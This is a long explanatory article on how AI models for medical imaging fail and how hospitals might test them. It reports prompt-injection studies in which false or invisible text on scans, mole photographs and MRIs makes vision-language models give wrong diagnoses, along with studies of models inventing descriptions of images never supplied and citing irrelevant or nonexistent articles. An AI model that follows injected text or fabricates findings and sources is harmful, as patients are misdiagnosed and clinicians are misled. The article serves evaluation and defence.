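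Zhang and colleagues also made the models describe the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a verdict. The injected text led to errors in these descriptions too, which the researchers interpret as evidence that it disrupts perception and not only the final decision. This is plausible but hard to establish from the descriptions, since a model might produce ones that fit a verdict the injected text had already determined. Reasoning in steps was an unreliable defence. On the altered bleeding clips, it raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini's from 50% to 37%.

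All four models were out of date when the researchers ran the tests in February 2026. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 that December, according to *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography*. Alibaba had replaced Qwen 2.5-VL with Qwen3-VL. Newer releases have also replaced the Claude and GPT models in the oncology experiment.

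### Tests on models from 2026

Altered inputs still mislead newer models. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 through their public websites in April 2026, using 52 close-up images, 26 of harmless moles and 26 of invasive melanomas. Accuracy on the original images was between 58% and 62%, not much better than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised every harmless mole but missed 22 of the 26 melanomas. When the researchers added a one-word label with the wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell to between 0% and 1.9% for all three models.

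The label was always wrong, so an accuracy of 0% means that the models repeated it every time, not that it made them unable to analyse the image. If an attacker who didn't know the diagnoses had labelled the images at random, accuracy would have been around 50%, which is why the researchers describe their design as a worst case. The result is still alarming for patients, because whoever writes the label effectively decides the diagnosis.

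The models' stated confidence did not fall, and their other answers, such as the location of the mole, hardly changed, so neither would have warned a user of the error. Repeating the query would not have exposed it either, because the models gave the same wrong answer on the altered images almost every time, whereas on the original images they changed their diagnosis between runs in 15% to 25% of cases. The label was equally effective in each part of the file tested, so a signature that covered only the pixels would not protect against it.

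*OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models* (Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, none of them validated for diagnosis, on a larger set of 600 brain MRI studies. When the image contained a visible false report, all ten models reported a tumour in every healthy patient. When the image contained text that human reviewers could not see, median accuracy fell from 69% to 43%, and the median false-positive rate rose to 84%. Warning the models about such text raised accuracy to only 56%, and three models still classified every healthy scan as positive.

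Because the text is invisible, a radiologist could not find the tampering by inspecting the image, but she could still notice that there was no tumour. Having her read the scan herself is therefore a much better safeguard than asking her to look for signs of manipulation.

### Two checks on the same altered image

A hospital might instead run two programs on each image and investigate when they disagree. In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) tested this on 344 photographs of skin lesions. One part of their system searched a collection for similar images and took the majority diagnosis among them. The other was a vision-language model, which was given the photograph and the search results. They used two small open models for this role and averaged their results.

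Each part could answer only "cancer" or "not cancer", so when both were wrong, they gave the same answer. Comparing their answers could therefore reveal an error only when exactly one part was wrong. On photographs with false text, at least one part was wrong in about 77% of cases and both were wrong in 55%, so the comparison caught only 29% of the cases with an error.

When the researchers swapped the order of two processing steps, both parts were wrong in 35% of cases, and the comparison caught 57% of the cases with at least one error. The share of cases with an error stayed at around four in five, so the new order made more of the errors detectable without making the system more accurate.

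More detailed answers would help somewhat, because two wrong answers could then differ. A better check would use evidence the attacker hasn't altered. For the man with the nodule, that might be last year's CT from another hospital.

### Changes nobody intended

An irrelevant feature of an image can change the diagnosis even when nobody has tampered with the image. In shortcut learning, a model learns to use a feature that accompanies the disease in its training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that prints a marker on the film. A model trained there could learn to treat the marker as a sign of pneumonia. It would do well on that hospital's test images but fail at a hospital that uses different markers.

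analytica-world's *What are the risks of large language or base models* describes experiments in which added text, including handwritten labels, impaired the judgement of Claude and GPT-4o on pathology images. Laboratories write on slides for perfectly good reasons, so a model could make this mistake without anyone trying to deceive it. A hospital could remove all text before analysis, but it would have to do so carefully, because the text on an X-ray may include the marker that distinguishes left from right.

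*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that vision-language models can sometimes answer questions about a chest X-ray without relying on the image. A correct answer reached by this shortcut has little diagnostic value, because the same question about a different patient would probably get the same answer.

Equipment changes are another risk. If a scanner software update makes every CT slightly smoother, a nodule that used to score 0.62 might score 0.58 and fall below the alert threshold of 0.60. The nightly test would not detect this because its 200 stored CTs predate the update. The hospital would also have to monitor new scans, for instance by checking whether the share that trigger an alert changes after the update.

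Ordinary image damage is usually less harmful than a deliberate change of similar size. Paul and colleagues measured how much false text altered the numbers that one model used to represent an image, and how much blurring and compression did. The average shift was 0.36 for the text and 0.30 for the damage. The text shifted the numbers towards the false diagnosis, but the damage shifted them in no consistent diagnostic direction, much as random noise mostly cancelled out in the toy classifier.

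Small changes can still matter in difficult cases. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish two kinds of brain tumour on MRI. Changes to the image or the wording of the question reversed GPT-5.4's answer for 3% to 14% of patients, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's for 3% to 21%. The researchers also removed the slices that showed the tumour, making "unsure" the right answer. On one type of MRI, Gemini 2.5 Pro still named a tumour for at least 41% of patients.

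### Rare anatomy

Some unaltered scans mislead models because the patient's body is unusual. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) asked 25 vision-language models simple questions, such as how many kidneys were visible, about 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants. Average accuracy was 71% on the typical images and 28% on the rare ones. GPT-5 scored highest on the rare images, at 44%. Three medical students averaged 83%, so the images were not especially hard for people.

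Many of the wrong answers described the usual anatomy instead of the patient's. The models counted five fingers in 74% of cases with more than five, and two kidneys in 96% of cases where the kidneys had fused into one. Within one family of models, accuracy on the rare images rose only from 25.0% for the smallest model to 25.9% for the largest, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. Telling the models that the anatomy might be unusual typically raised accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points. Leading models chose "unsure" for only 2.5% of the rare images when it was an option.

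Such patients are too common to ignore. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, the best-known form of fused kidney, so a hospital that scans 50,000 abdomens a year would see about 100 cases. Mayer and colleagues caution that their results do not apply to conventional software built for a single task.

### Adversarial training

Developers can try to make a model resistant by training it on altered images. In adversarial training, they look for the model parameters θ that solve

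min over θ of the average of [max over ‖d‖ ≤ e of loss(θ, x + d)]

The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. For each training image, the software searches for the small change that makes the loss as large as possible. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on that altered image, and repeats both steps many times. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* applied this method to medical images in 2021.

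In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) used it on a small vision-language model that answers multiple-choice questions about eight types of medical image. They compared the original model, a version with ordinary medical training and a version with adversarial training. The table shows the variants that write out their reasoning before answering.

| Version of the model | Clean images | Altered images |
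|---|---:|---:|
| Original, no medical training | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary medical training | 94.3% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial training (SafeMed-R1) | 91.5% | 84.5% |

Compared with ordinary medical training, adversarial training lowered the model's score by about 3 percentage points on clean images and raised it by 59 on altered ones. The original model is also a relevant comparison. Its score fell only to 59.5% on altered images, so ordinary medical training seems to have made the model much more fragile, and part of SafeMed-R1's gain came from undoing that damage. SafeMed-R1 scored 25 points higher than the original model on altered images. This figure is approximate because the original model's score for each image type is a whole percentage, which suggests that the researchers tested it on far fewer questions.

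The test also used the same kind of attack as the training. Pramana and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try others, including attacks through text or attacks designed to get around the defence. A hospital therefore can't conclude from the 84.5% that the model would resist an attacker who knew about the defence, or that it would ignore a false label.

### What a certified radius guarantees

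Randomized smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a test against known attacks. The software makes many copies of a scan, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large margin, no small change to the scan can overturn it. The theorem that Pramana and colleagues adapt gives the size of change that the answer is certain to survive, called the certified radius:

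R = (σ ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

σ is the strength of the noise, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.25 on a scale from black (0) to white (1), and the model's output is "nodule" for 90% of the noisy copies and "no nodule" for 10%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R is about 0.32.

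This radius limits the total change across the image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. If only one pixel changed, it could change by up to 0.32, about a third of the way from black to white. But if every pixel in a 512 by 512 slice changed equally, each could change by only 0.32 ÷ 512, or about 0.0006. The invisible change that misled the toy classifier was more than six times as large, so the guarantee would not cover it.

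The certificate also doesn't show that the answer is correct, since a consistent mistake can have a large certified radius. The guarantee normally doesn't cover added text or a rotated image, because these change many pixels by large amounts. The software must estimate the probabilities from a limited number of noisy copies, so a small chance of error remains.

More noise allows a larger certified radius but may hide small findings such as an 8 mm nodule. Smoothing is also slow. If one analysis of the man's CT takes 85 seconds, 1,000 noisy copies would take almost 24 hours on the same computer. Pramana and colleagues describe smoothing as part of their defence but report no certified radii. They call its use on realistic medical workloads an open problem.

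### Easier options for an attacker

One objection is that someone able to alter a hospital's scans would have simpler ways to do harm. An intruder could delete the man's CT, swap his name with another patient's, edit the report, or encrypt the archive and demand a ransom. Forging the scan would deceive the radiologist as well as the software, whereas the radiologist could still see the nodule after an adversarial perturbation. Zhang and colleagues concede that there is little evidence of how common prompt injection attacks are or what harm they cause.

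This reply is largely convincing when the attacker is an intruder in a hospital where a radiologist reads every scan. The hospital would gain more from securing its network and checking signatures than from adversarial training, because those measures also protect against the simpler attacks.

The reply is weaker when the attacker submits the image. A clinic that wants an insurer's software to approve a procedure doesn't have to break into anything, because it sends the image itself. A subtle change may also suit the clinic better than an obvious forgery if a human auditor might look at the image later. The clinic could commit simpler fraud, such as billing for a procedure it never performed, but an auditor might find that easier to prove.

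Prompt injection also takes much less skill than computing a perturbation. D'Antonoli, an expert quoted by Healthcare in Europe, warns that language models make cyberattacks far easier for non-experts. An attacker doesn't need access to the hospital's network either. Clusmann and colleagues note that many scans come from outside clinics, sometimes on unprotected discs, and that data may pass through other insecure systems on the way to the company that runs the model.

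An altered image is most likely to go unnoticed when no clinician will also read it. If a patient sends a photograph of a mole to a chatbot, there may be no dermatologist to notice the model's mistake, and a phone photograph usually has no signed original to compare it with. In a hospital, the risk is that the radiologist trusts the software's answer and looks less carefully at the scan.

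## Tests of the explanations, confidence scores and sources that models give

AI software often gives a reason to believe its findings, such as a heat map, a confidence score, a few sentences of reasoning or a list of references. It might colour the man's nodule red, report a confidence of 0.87 and add that an irregular edge suggests cancer.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, faithful if it reflects what drove the model's answer, and correct if it is true of the patient. Suppose a model reacted to a surgical clip beside a nodule instead of the nodule itself, which is an example of shortcut learning. A heat map centred on the nodule would be plausible but unfaithful, while one centred on the clip would be faithful but look like a mistake, and neither would show whether the patient has cancer.

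### How software computes a heat map

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if one pixel changed very slightly. If S(x) is the score for "nodule" on scan x, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

The software runs the scan through the model to get the score, then works backwards through the network to calculate the gradient for every pixel in a single pass. It colours the pixels with the largest gradients red.

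*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a model that has only two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is the pair of weights. If these are 3 and 0.5, the first pixel gets six times the value of the second in every patient's map, because the gradient of a linear model doesn't depend on the scan. A neural network's gradient does depend on the scan, but the map still shows only the effect of tiny changes, not what the score would be if the nodule were absent.

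Grad-CAM, a widely used method, produces a coarser map. An image-reading network condenses the scan into a stack of small grids, each responding to some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid in the last layer by its average gradient, adds the grids together, keeps the positive values and enlarges the result to the size of the image. A typical network ends with grids of 7 by 7 cells. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell is about 5 cm across, so the map could hardly pick out an 8 mm nodule.

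### Randomization tests

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if a map shows what a model has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. In one test, they replaced the model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. In another, they trained a model on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, which left it no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

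Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, did too. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. Such a map could neatly outline the nodule on the man's CT even if the model had learned nothing about nodules.

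However, the result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested Guided Backpropagation on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and the method passed. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested it on chest X-rays, and it passed there too. A hospital should therefore want this test repeated on the kind of scan it uses.

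### Heat maps compared with radiologists' outlines

Arun and colleagues also checked whether the maps covered the disease. They applied eight methods to X-rays showing a collapsed lung or pneumonia, and scored each map from 0 to 1 on how well it covered diseased pixels without covering healthy ones.

| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best heat map (a method called XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
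| Average outline from other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Software trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average outline doesn't depend on the patient's X-ray, yet it did as well as or better than most of the heat maps. Arun and colleagues recommend that users who want to know where the disease is use software trained for that task.

XRAI scored best at locating disease but failed the randomization test on both sets of X-rays, because its maps changed too little when random weights replaced the trained ones. The maps still depended on the model to some extent, since they located disease significantly better with trained weights than with random ones.

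The researchers also trained the same type of network twice and compared the heat maps. On a scale where 1 means identical, the maps for collapsed lungs scored from 0.176 to 0.643, depending on the method. Two networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.976. The lower scores don't prove that the heat maps misrepresented what each network relied on, because two networks can reach the same answer from different evidence. But after a software update, a radiologist might see the heat map move while the finding stayed the same.

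*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set to show how well radiologists agree. The researchers measured the overlap between outlines and recorded a hit whenever a saliency map's hottest pixel fell inside the reference outline.

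Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but on average its overlap was 26.6% worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% worse. The gap was widest for lung lesions, the category closest to the man's nodule, where overlap was 76.2% worse. Small or irregularly shaped findings were the hardest to locate. Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists' on two findings that tend to be diffuse, including consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

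The model's heat maps could be poor even when its diagnoses were good. It was excellent at recognising support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, yet the hottest pixel on the map landed on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues point out that the fault could lie with the map or with the model, which may have recognised the device from something else in the image.

Three-dimensional scans may be harder still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a conventional 3D network and judged that 37 highlighted the right slice and none pointed to the core of the lesion. Only one person rated the maps, and the paper promotes a rival method, but personal judgment is unlikely to explain a result of zero out of 150.

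### Removing the highlighted region

Comparing a map with radiologists' judgments can't show whether it is faithful, because the model may have used something the radiologists ignored. A more direct test removes the highlighted parts of the image and measures how far the model's confidence falls. If the map is faithful, confidence should drop quickly.

The result of removing the patches that an explanation ranks as important depends on how researchers remove them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven explanation methods on breast MRI. When patches were blacked out, the model's average confidence was 0.347 in the order Grad-CAM chose and 0.355 in random order, so Grad-CAM seemed hardly better than chance. When the model skipped the patches instead, the figures were 0.336 and 0.512, and Grad-CAM clearly did better than chance. The training data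 contained nothing like the blacked-out scans, so the black patches probably disrupted the model wherever they were.

Grad-CAM and one other method did best overall, but which of the two ranked higher depended on how patches were removed. A vendor's claim that its heat maps are faithful therefore means little unless the vendor also states how it removed the highlighted regions. The model classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, and Poolpol and colleagues caution that the ranking of methods might differ for a more accurate model.

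### Heat maps as warnings of error

A hospital mainly needs to know whether a strange-looking saliency map is a sign that the finding is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on 25,554 X-rays. They trained two models on data from one American hospital, then evaluated them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the models' positive findings were false, so there were many errors to detect.

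Each map's score measured how strongly its heat was concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image. In random pairs of one correct and one wrong finding from the first model at the training hospital, the correct finding had the better map score only 48% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The correct finding had the higher confidence, measured by how far the model's score was from the threshold, 65% of the time. Adding the map to a detector that already used confidence did not improve this figure by more than 1.1 percentage points at any site.

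In Hanoi, adding the map made the detector worse for the first model. The detector had learned from the training hospital, where findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, but in Hanoi such findings were less likely to be wrong. When the researchers refitted the detector with local labels, the maps helped to find some missed diseases, but a hospital would need a set of correctly labelled X-rays to do the same.

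The score would rate a map that highlighted the wrong lung as highly as one that highlighted the right lung, and a radiologist would notice more than it measures. Still, both models' maps had passed the randomization test, so passing it evidently doesn't make a heat map useful for catching errors.

### What a confidence of 0.87 means

Confidence was the better warning sign in that experiment, but a score such as 0.87 is useful only if the model is right about 87% of the time when it gives that score. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration.

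| Stated confidence | Marks | Real nodules if calibrated | Real nodules found |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The detector is well calibrated at 40% but overconfident at 80%, where only 60% of its marks are real nodules. The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases at each confidence level. Here it is half of 20 points plus half of 0, or 10 percentage points. A real test needs far more than ten cases. With only five marks at 80%, even a perfectly calibrated detector would have three or fewer real nodules about a quarter of the time.

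A detector can be well calibrated without being useful. If half of its marks are real and it gives every mark a confidence of 50%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help anyone tell the real marks from the false ones.

Like positive predictive value, calibration depends on how common the finding is. Suppose a confidence score of 0.87 was accurate in a test set where half the cases had a nodule. In a hospital where only one case in ten has a nodule, and nothing else differs, the same evidence would justify a confidence of only about 43%. Even a well-calibrated score of 0.87 for "nodule" does not mean an 87% chance of cancer, since most nodules are harmless.

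Chapagai and colleagues found that the models still ranked patients well at new hospitals, but the thresholds set at the training hospital often failed there. At Stanford, the first model's sensitivity for oedema, which is fluid in the lungs, fell from 42.4% to 0.8% (one of 121 cases). The model still tended to give patients with oedema higher scores than patients without it, but almost all of these scores were below the threshold. Local recalibration could fix much of this, but the hospital would first have to notice the problem.

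Even in the best case, confidence scores were only modestly useful for identifying false findings. In Hanoi, discarding the less confident half of the first model's positive findings reduced the share that were false from 56.6% to 42.1%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single score with a set of possible diagnoses that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any model that gives each diagnosis a score. For the man's nodule, a hospital could proceed as follows:

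1. It collects 99 earlier scans with known diagnoses that the developer did not use for training.
2. For each scan, it subtracts the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. A high result means that the model gave the truth a low probability.
3. It sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose this is 0.75.
4. For the man's scan, it keeps every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.75, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 25%.

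If the model gives 55% to cancer, 35% to a benign nodule and 10% to a blood vessel, the set is "cancer or benign nodule".

In general, with n calibration cases and an accepted error rate α, the cut-off is result number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α

The proof depends on where the result for the man's true diagnosis, which is still unknown, ranks among those of the 99 earlier patients. If all 100 patients were equally likely to have arrived in any order, his result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case his set includes the true diagnosis.

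This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces large sets, and a set such as "cancer, benign nodule or blood vessel" is too broad to be useful.

The guarantee holds only if new patients resemble the calibration cases. A new scanner, a different hospital or a change in which patients doctors refer can break it. Chapagai and colleagues didn't test conformal prediction, but a conformal cut-off carried over from another hospital could fail for the same reason their oedema threshold did.

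The guarantee is also an average over all patients, so it can hold even when the sets for a subgroup are often wrong. Suppose a hospital asks for 90% and has 1,000 patients, 900 of whom have never had lung surgery. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 855 (95%) of those 900 but for only 45 of the 100 patients with earlier surgery, the total is 900 of 1,000, which is exactly the 90% the hospital asked for. Calibrating the surgery group separately would solve the problem, but only if the hospital has enough past cases from that group and already suspects that it is different.

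The 90% also does not apply to each possible answer. Among patients whose set contains only "cancer", the share who have cancer could be well below 90%.

### Descriptions of scans that nobody supplied

Vision-language models can also explain their answers in words. Leaving out the scan is a simple way to test whether those words describe it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without attaching any images, such as what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind evaluators often add, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

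When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing images in five medical fields, it named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. Its common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If the orchestrator failed to attach the man's CT, such a model could return a fluent description of a tumour. The failure would show in the audit log's image count, but probably not in the text.

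The same behavior inflates test scores. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six widely used benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It answered the test questions without the images, using patterns in the wording, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Removing every question that any of three models could answer without the image left 23% of the questions in a microscopy benchmark, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That drop somewhat overstates the problem, because the filter also removes questions that models answered by lucky guesses, including any that a model could have answered properly from the image.

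*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers a hypothesis that fits the pattern in Gemini's answers. Training data never include cases where the image is missing, and a model that ignores the image can do almost as well on the usual training objective as one that uses it. When the image is missing, the model answers with what the question makes likely. Because striking images are more likely to end up in collections, these answers lean towards disease. In the paper's own tests, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of the questions, a figure that includes lucky guesses. Across ten subject areas, the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points.

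Asadi and colleagues suggest asking each question with and without the image and comparing the answers. They report a mirage rate of zero for a system for heart images that includes such checks, although its component models had rates above zero.

### Whether stated reasons match the real ones

Models' written reasoning about missing images looked just like their reasoning about real ones, so a fluent description of an irregular edge does not prove that the model used the edge. To test whether a model used the evidence it cites, researchers need cases in which they know what the answer depended on.

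Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, built such a collection from X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around findings. They asked six open models whether each finding was present and kept a case only if it met three conditions:

- The model answered correctly.
- The answer changed when editing software removed the finding from the box.
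- The answer stayed the same when the software altered everything outside the box.

This left 3,940 cases in which the answer had depended on the boxed region. When the researchers asked the models to mark the evidence for their direct yes-or-no answers, the models couldn't reliably point to that region. The area they marked overlapped the expert's box by only 2% to 8%, depending on the dataset.

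Other methods were not much better. The one with the highest overlap on two of the three datasets included nearly all of the expert's box every time, probably because it marked most of the image. The researchers' own method covers one anatomical region at a time and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. Its average overlap was between 15% and 54%. Xiong and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had used the right region, so the experiment can't show how often models rely on something else.

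Another approach is to build software whose explanation is a record of the steps it carried out. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes software of this kind that makes recommendations about dengue, malaria and influenza from tables of clinical data rather than images. Each recommendation lists the patient's data, the rule that applied and the source of the rule. When the researchers planted 450 faults in these records, such as an invented rule number, their checking program found them all.

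Such a record is faithful because the listed rules did produce the recommendation, though the software may leave out some of the data. The record is correct only if the rules and data are correct. Das and colleagues state that their checks establish consistency, not clinical truth. They found 12,117 entries in which one part of the software listed a measurement as available and another listed it as missing. A nodule detector has no comparable list of rules to record, so this approach suits the steps after detection, such as choosing a follow-up interval.

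### Cited references

A draft report might recommend another CT in six months for a nodule and cite a guideline. The citation would help the radiologist only if the guideline exists and supports that recommendation. Even then, it wouldn't show that the patient has a nodule.

Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, tested citations that language models produced without access to a literature database. They used 36 scenarios about rare nerve and muscle diseases and looked up every cited article number in PubMed, the main index of medical research. None of the four models gave a relevant number when the prompt didn't ask for citations. When the prompt asked for them, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave 577 numbers. Of these, 15.3% led to a relevant article, 78.9% to a real article in an unrelated field and 5.9% to no article. A clinician who checked only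 whether the articles existed would have accepted about 94% of the citations.

According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier audit called SourceCheckup found that 50% to 90% of language models' responses lacked support from the sources they cited. Models that can search are better at finding real references. The developers of DeepRare, a system for rare diseases, report that physicians rated 95.4% of its references as accurate, but they also list invented web addresses among its errors.

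Ahmed and colleagues then asked three language models to rate how verifiable the answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some answers came from ordinary GPT-4.1 and others from a system the researchers had built, which draws on a database of claims linked to articles. The two kinds of answer scored almost the same, 4.34 and 4.59. Agreement between the three models was −0.09, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers then gave the models a report on which cited articles existed and were relevant. The ordinary answers' score fell to 1.38, the new system's barely changed, at 4.65, and agreement rose to 0.89. Without the report, the models had apparently scored how well-referenced an answer looked. Three neurologists also rated the answers without such a report, but they scored the new system's 0.67 to 1.65 points higher.

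The new system's citations were all real and in the right field, but only 37% of its claims had a citation beside them. The researchers report 99% agreement between claims and sources, but they counted a claim as agreeing if the article's abstract did not contradict it. The abstract directly supported the claim in only 53% of cases. GPT-4.1 checked the agreement and had also written the answers.

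A third version of GPT-4.1 received much of the same literature as plain text and produced no verifiable citations. Ahmed and colleagues had supplied the text without article numbers, so the model had none to copy. They conclude that a structured database is necessary, but including the numbers in the text might have helped a good deal.

A traceable claim can also be wrong. When the researchers planted 15 false statements in the database, the system repeated two of them. One was that steroids are harmful in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, although they are a standard treatment for it. A clinician could use the citation to discover the error, but only by reading the source.

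### Grounded reports

A grounded report links each sentence about a finding to a region of the image, usually marked with a box. For the man's CT, "8 mm nodule in the right lung" would come with a box around the nodule, so a radiologist could check the sentence in a second or two.

A tester scores such a report on both its text and its boxes. Suppose the software drafts three sentences about a chest X-ray and the tester compares them with a radiologist's report.

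| Draft sentence | In the radiologist's report | Overlap with the radiologist's box |
|---|---|---:|
| Nodule in the right lung | Yes | 60% |
| Fluid around the left lung | Yes | 10% |
| Enlarged heart | No | None to compare |

The radiologist also reported a rib fracture that the draft omits. Two of the three draft sentences are right, so precision is 67%. The draft includes two of the radiologist's three findings, so recall is also 67%. If the tester requires an overlap of at least 50%, only one of the two correct sentences has a correct box, so only one of the three draft sentences has both correct text and a correct box.

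Counting shared words is an unreliable way to match the sentences, because it would rate "There is a nodule" and "there is no nodule" as similar. Testers can use a language model to compare the meaning instead, but they should check a sample of its results by hand, given how the judges in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment behaved before they received the audit.

A high score shows that the text and boxes agree with a radiologist's, not that the model used the boxed region to write the sentence. The model could write "nodule" because of the patient's age and then put the box on a suitable round spot. A tester could check for this as Xiong and colleagues did, by editing the nodule out of the image and seeing whether the sentence disappears.

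Boxes are of little use for negative statements, which make up most of a normal report. "No collapsed lung", for example, refers to the whole of both lungs. If the software missed the man's nodule, the draft would have no sentence or box for it, and the radiologist would have to find it without help.

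## Controlled experiments on clinicians who receive wrong AI advice

If the software misses a patient's nodule, the diagnosis depends on whether the radiologist still finds it. Researchers investigate this in reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under different conditions. The researchers choose cases that the software gets wrong, or replace its output with deliberate errors, and measure how often the clinicians also make mistakes. In most of these experiments, wrong advice led clinicians to make many errors they would otherwise have avoided. How much this matters overall is harder to establish, because the same clinicians often benefit when the advice is right, and some give the software too little weight.

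### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers can sort each reading by whether the advice was right and whether the clinician followed it.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician doesn't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

When detection software leaves a scan unmarked, that counts as advice, because it suggests that there is nothing to find. A radiologist who trusts an unmarked scan and misses the man's nodule over-relies on the software just as much as one who accepts a false mark. The radiologist in the audit log, who rejected a correct mark on a cancer, under-relied on the software.

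The table records whether clinicians agreed with the AI, not whether it influenced them. A radiologist who would have missed the nodule anyway belongs in the over-reliance cell even if she never looked at the AI's output. Automation bias covers only cases in which she would have judged better without the AI. To measure it, researchers need to know what she would have concluded unaided, either from a separate reading without AI or from a comparable group of readers.

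A clinician who makes an error after receiving wrong advice has not necessarily behaved unreasonably. If the software is right about 95% of scans and a radiologist is unsure about a faint spot, it is sensible for her to give the software some weight, even though this will occasionally mislead her. She could avoid ever being misled only by ignoring the software, and then she would lose its help with all the other scans.

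### Wrong grades on mammograms

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes in detail an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

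| Readers' experience | Correct grades, right suggestion | Correct grades, wrong suggestion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

The higher percentages are for mammograms with correct AI suggestions, not for reading without AI, so each drop combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. For instance, if the inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% of mammograms correctly without AI, correct suggestions would have raised their score by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 40. Choosing the exact category is also a stricter test than deciding whether a woman needs further examination, so some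 of the wrong grades might have made no difference to her care.

### Eye movements when the software misses a cancer

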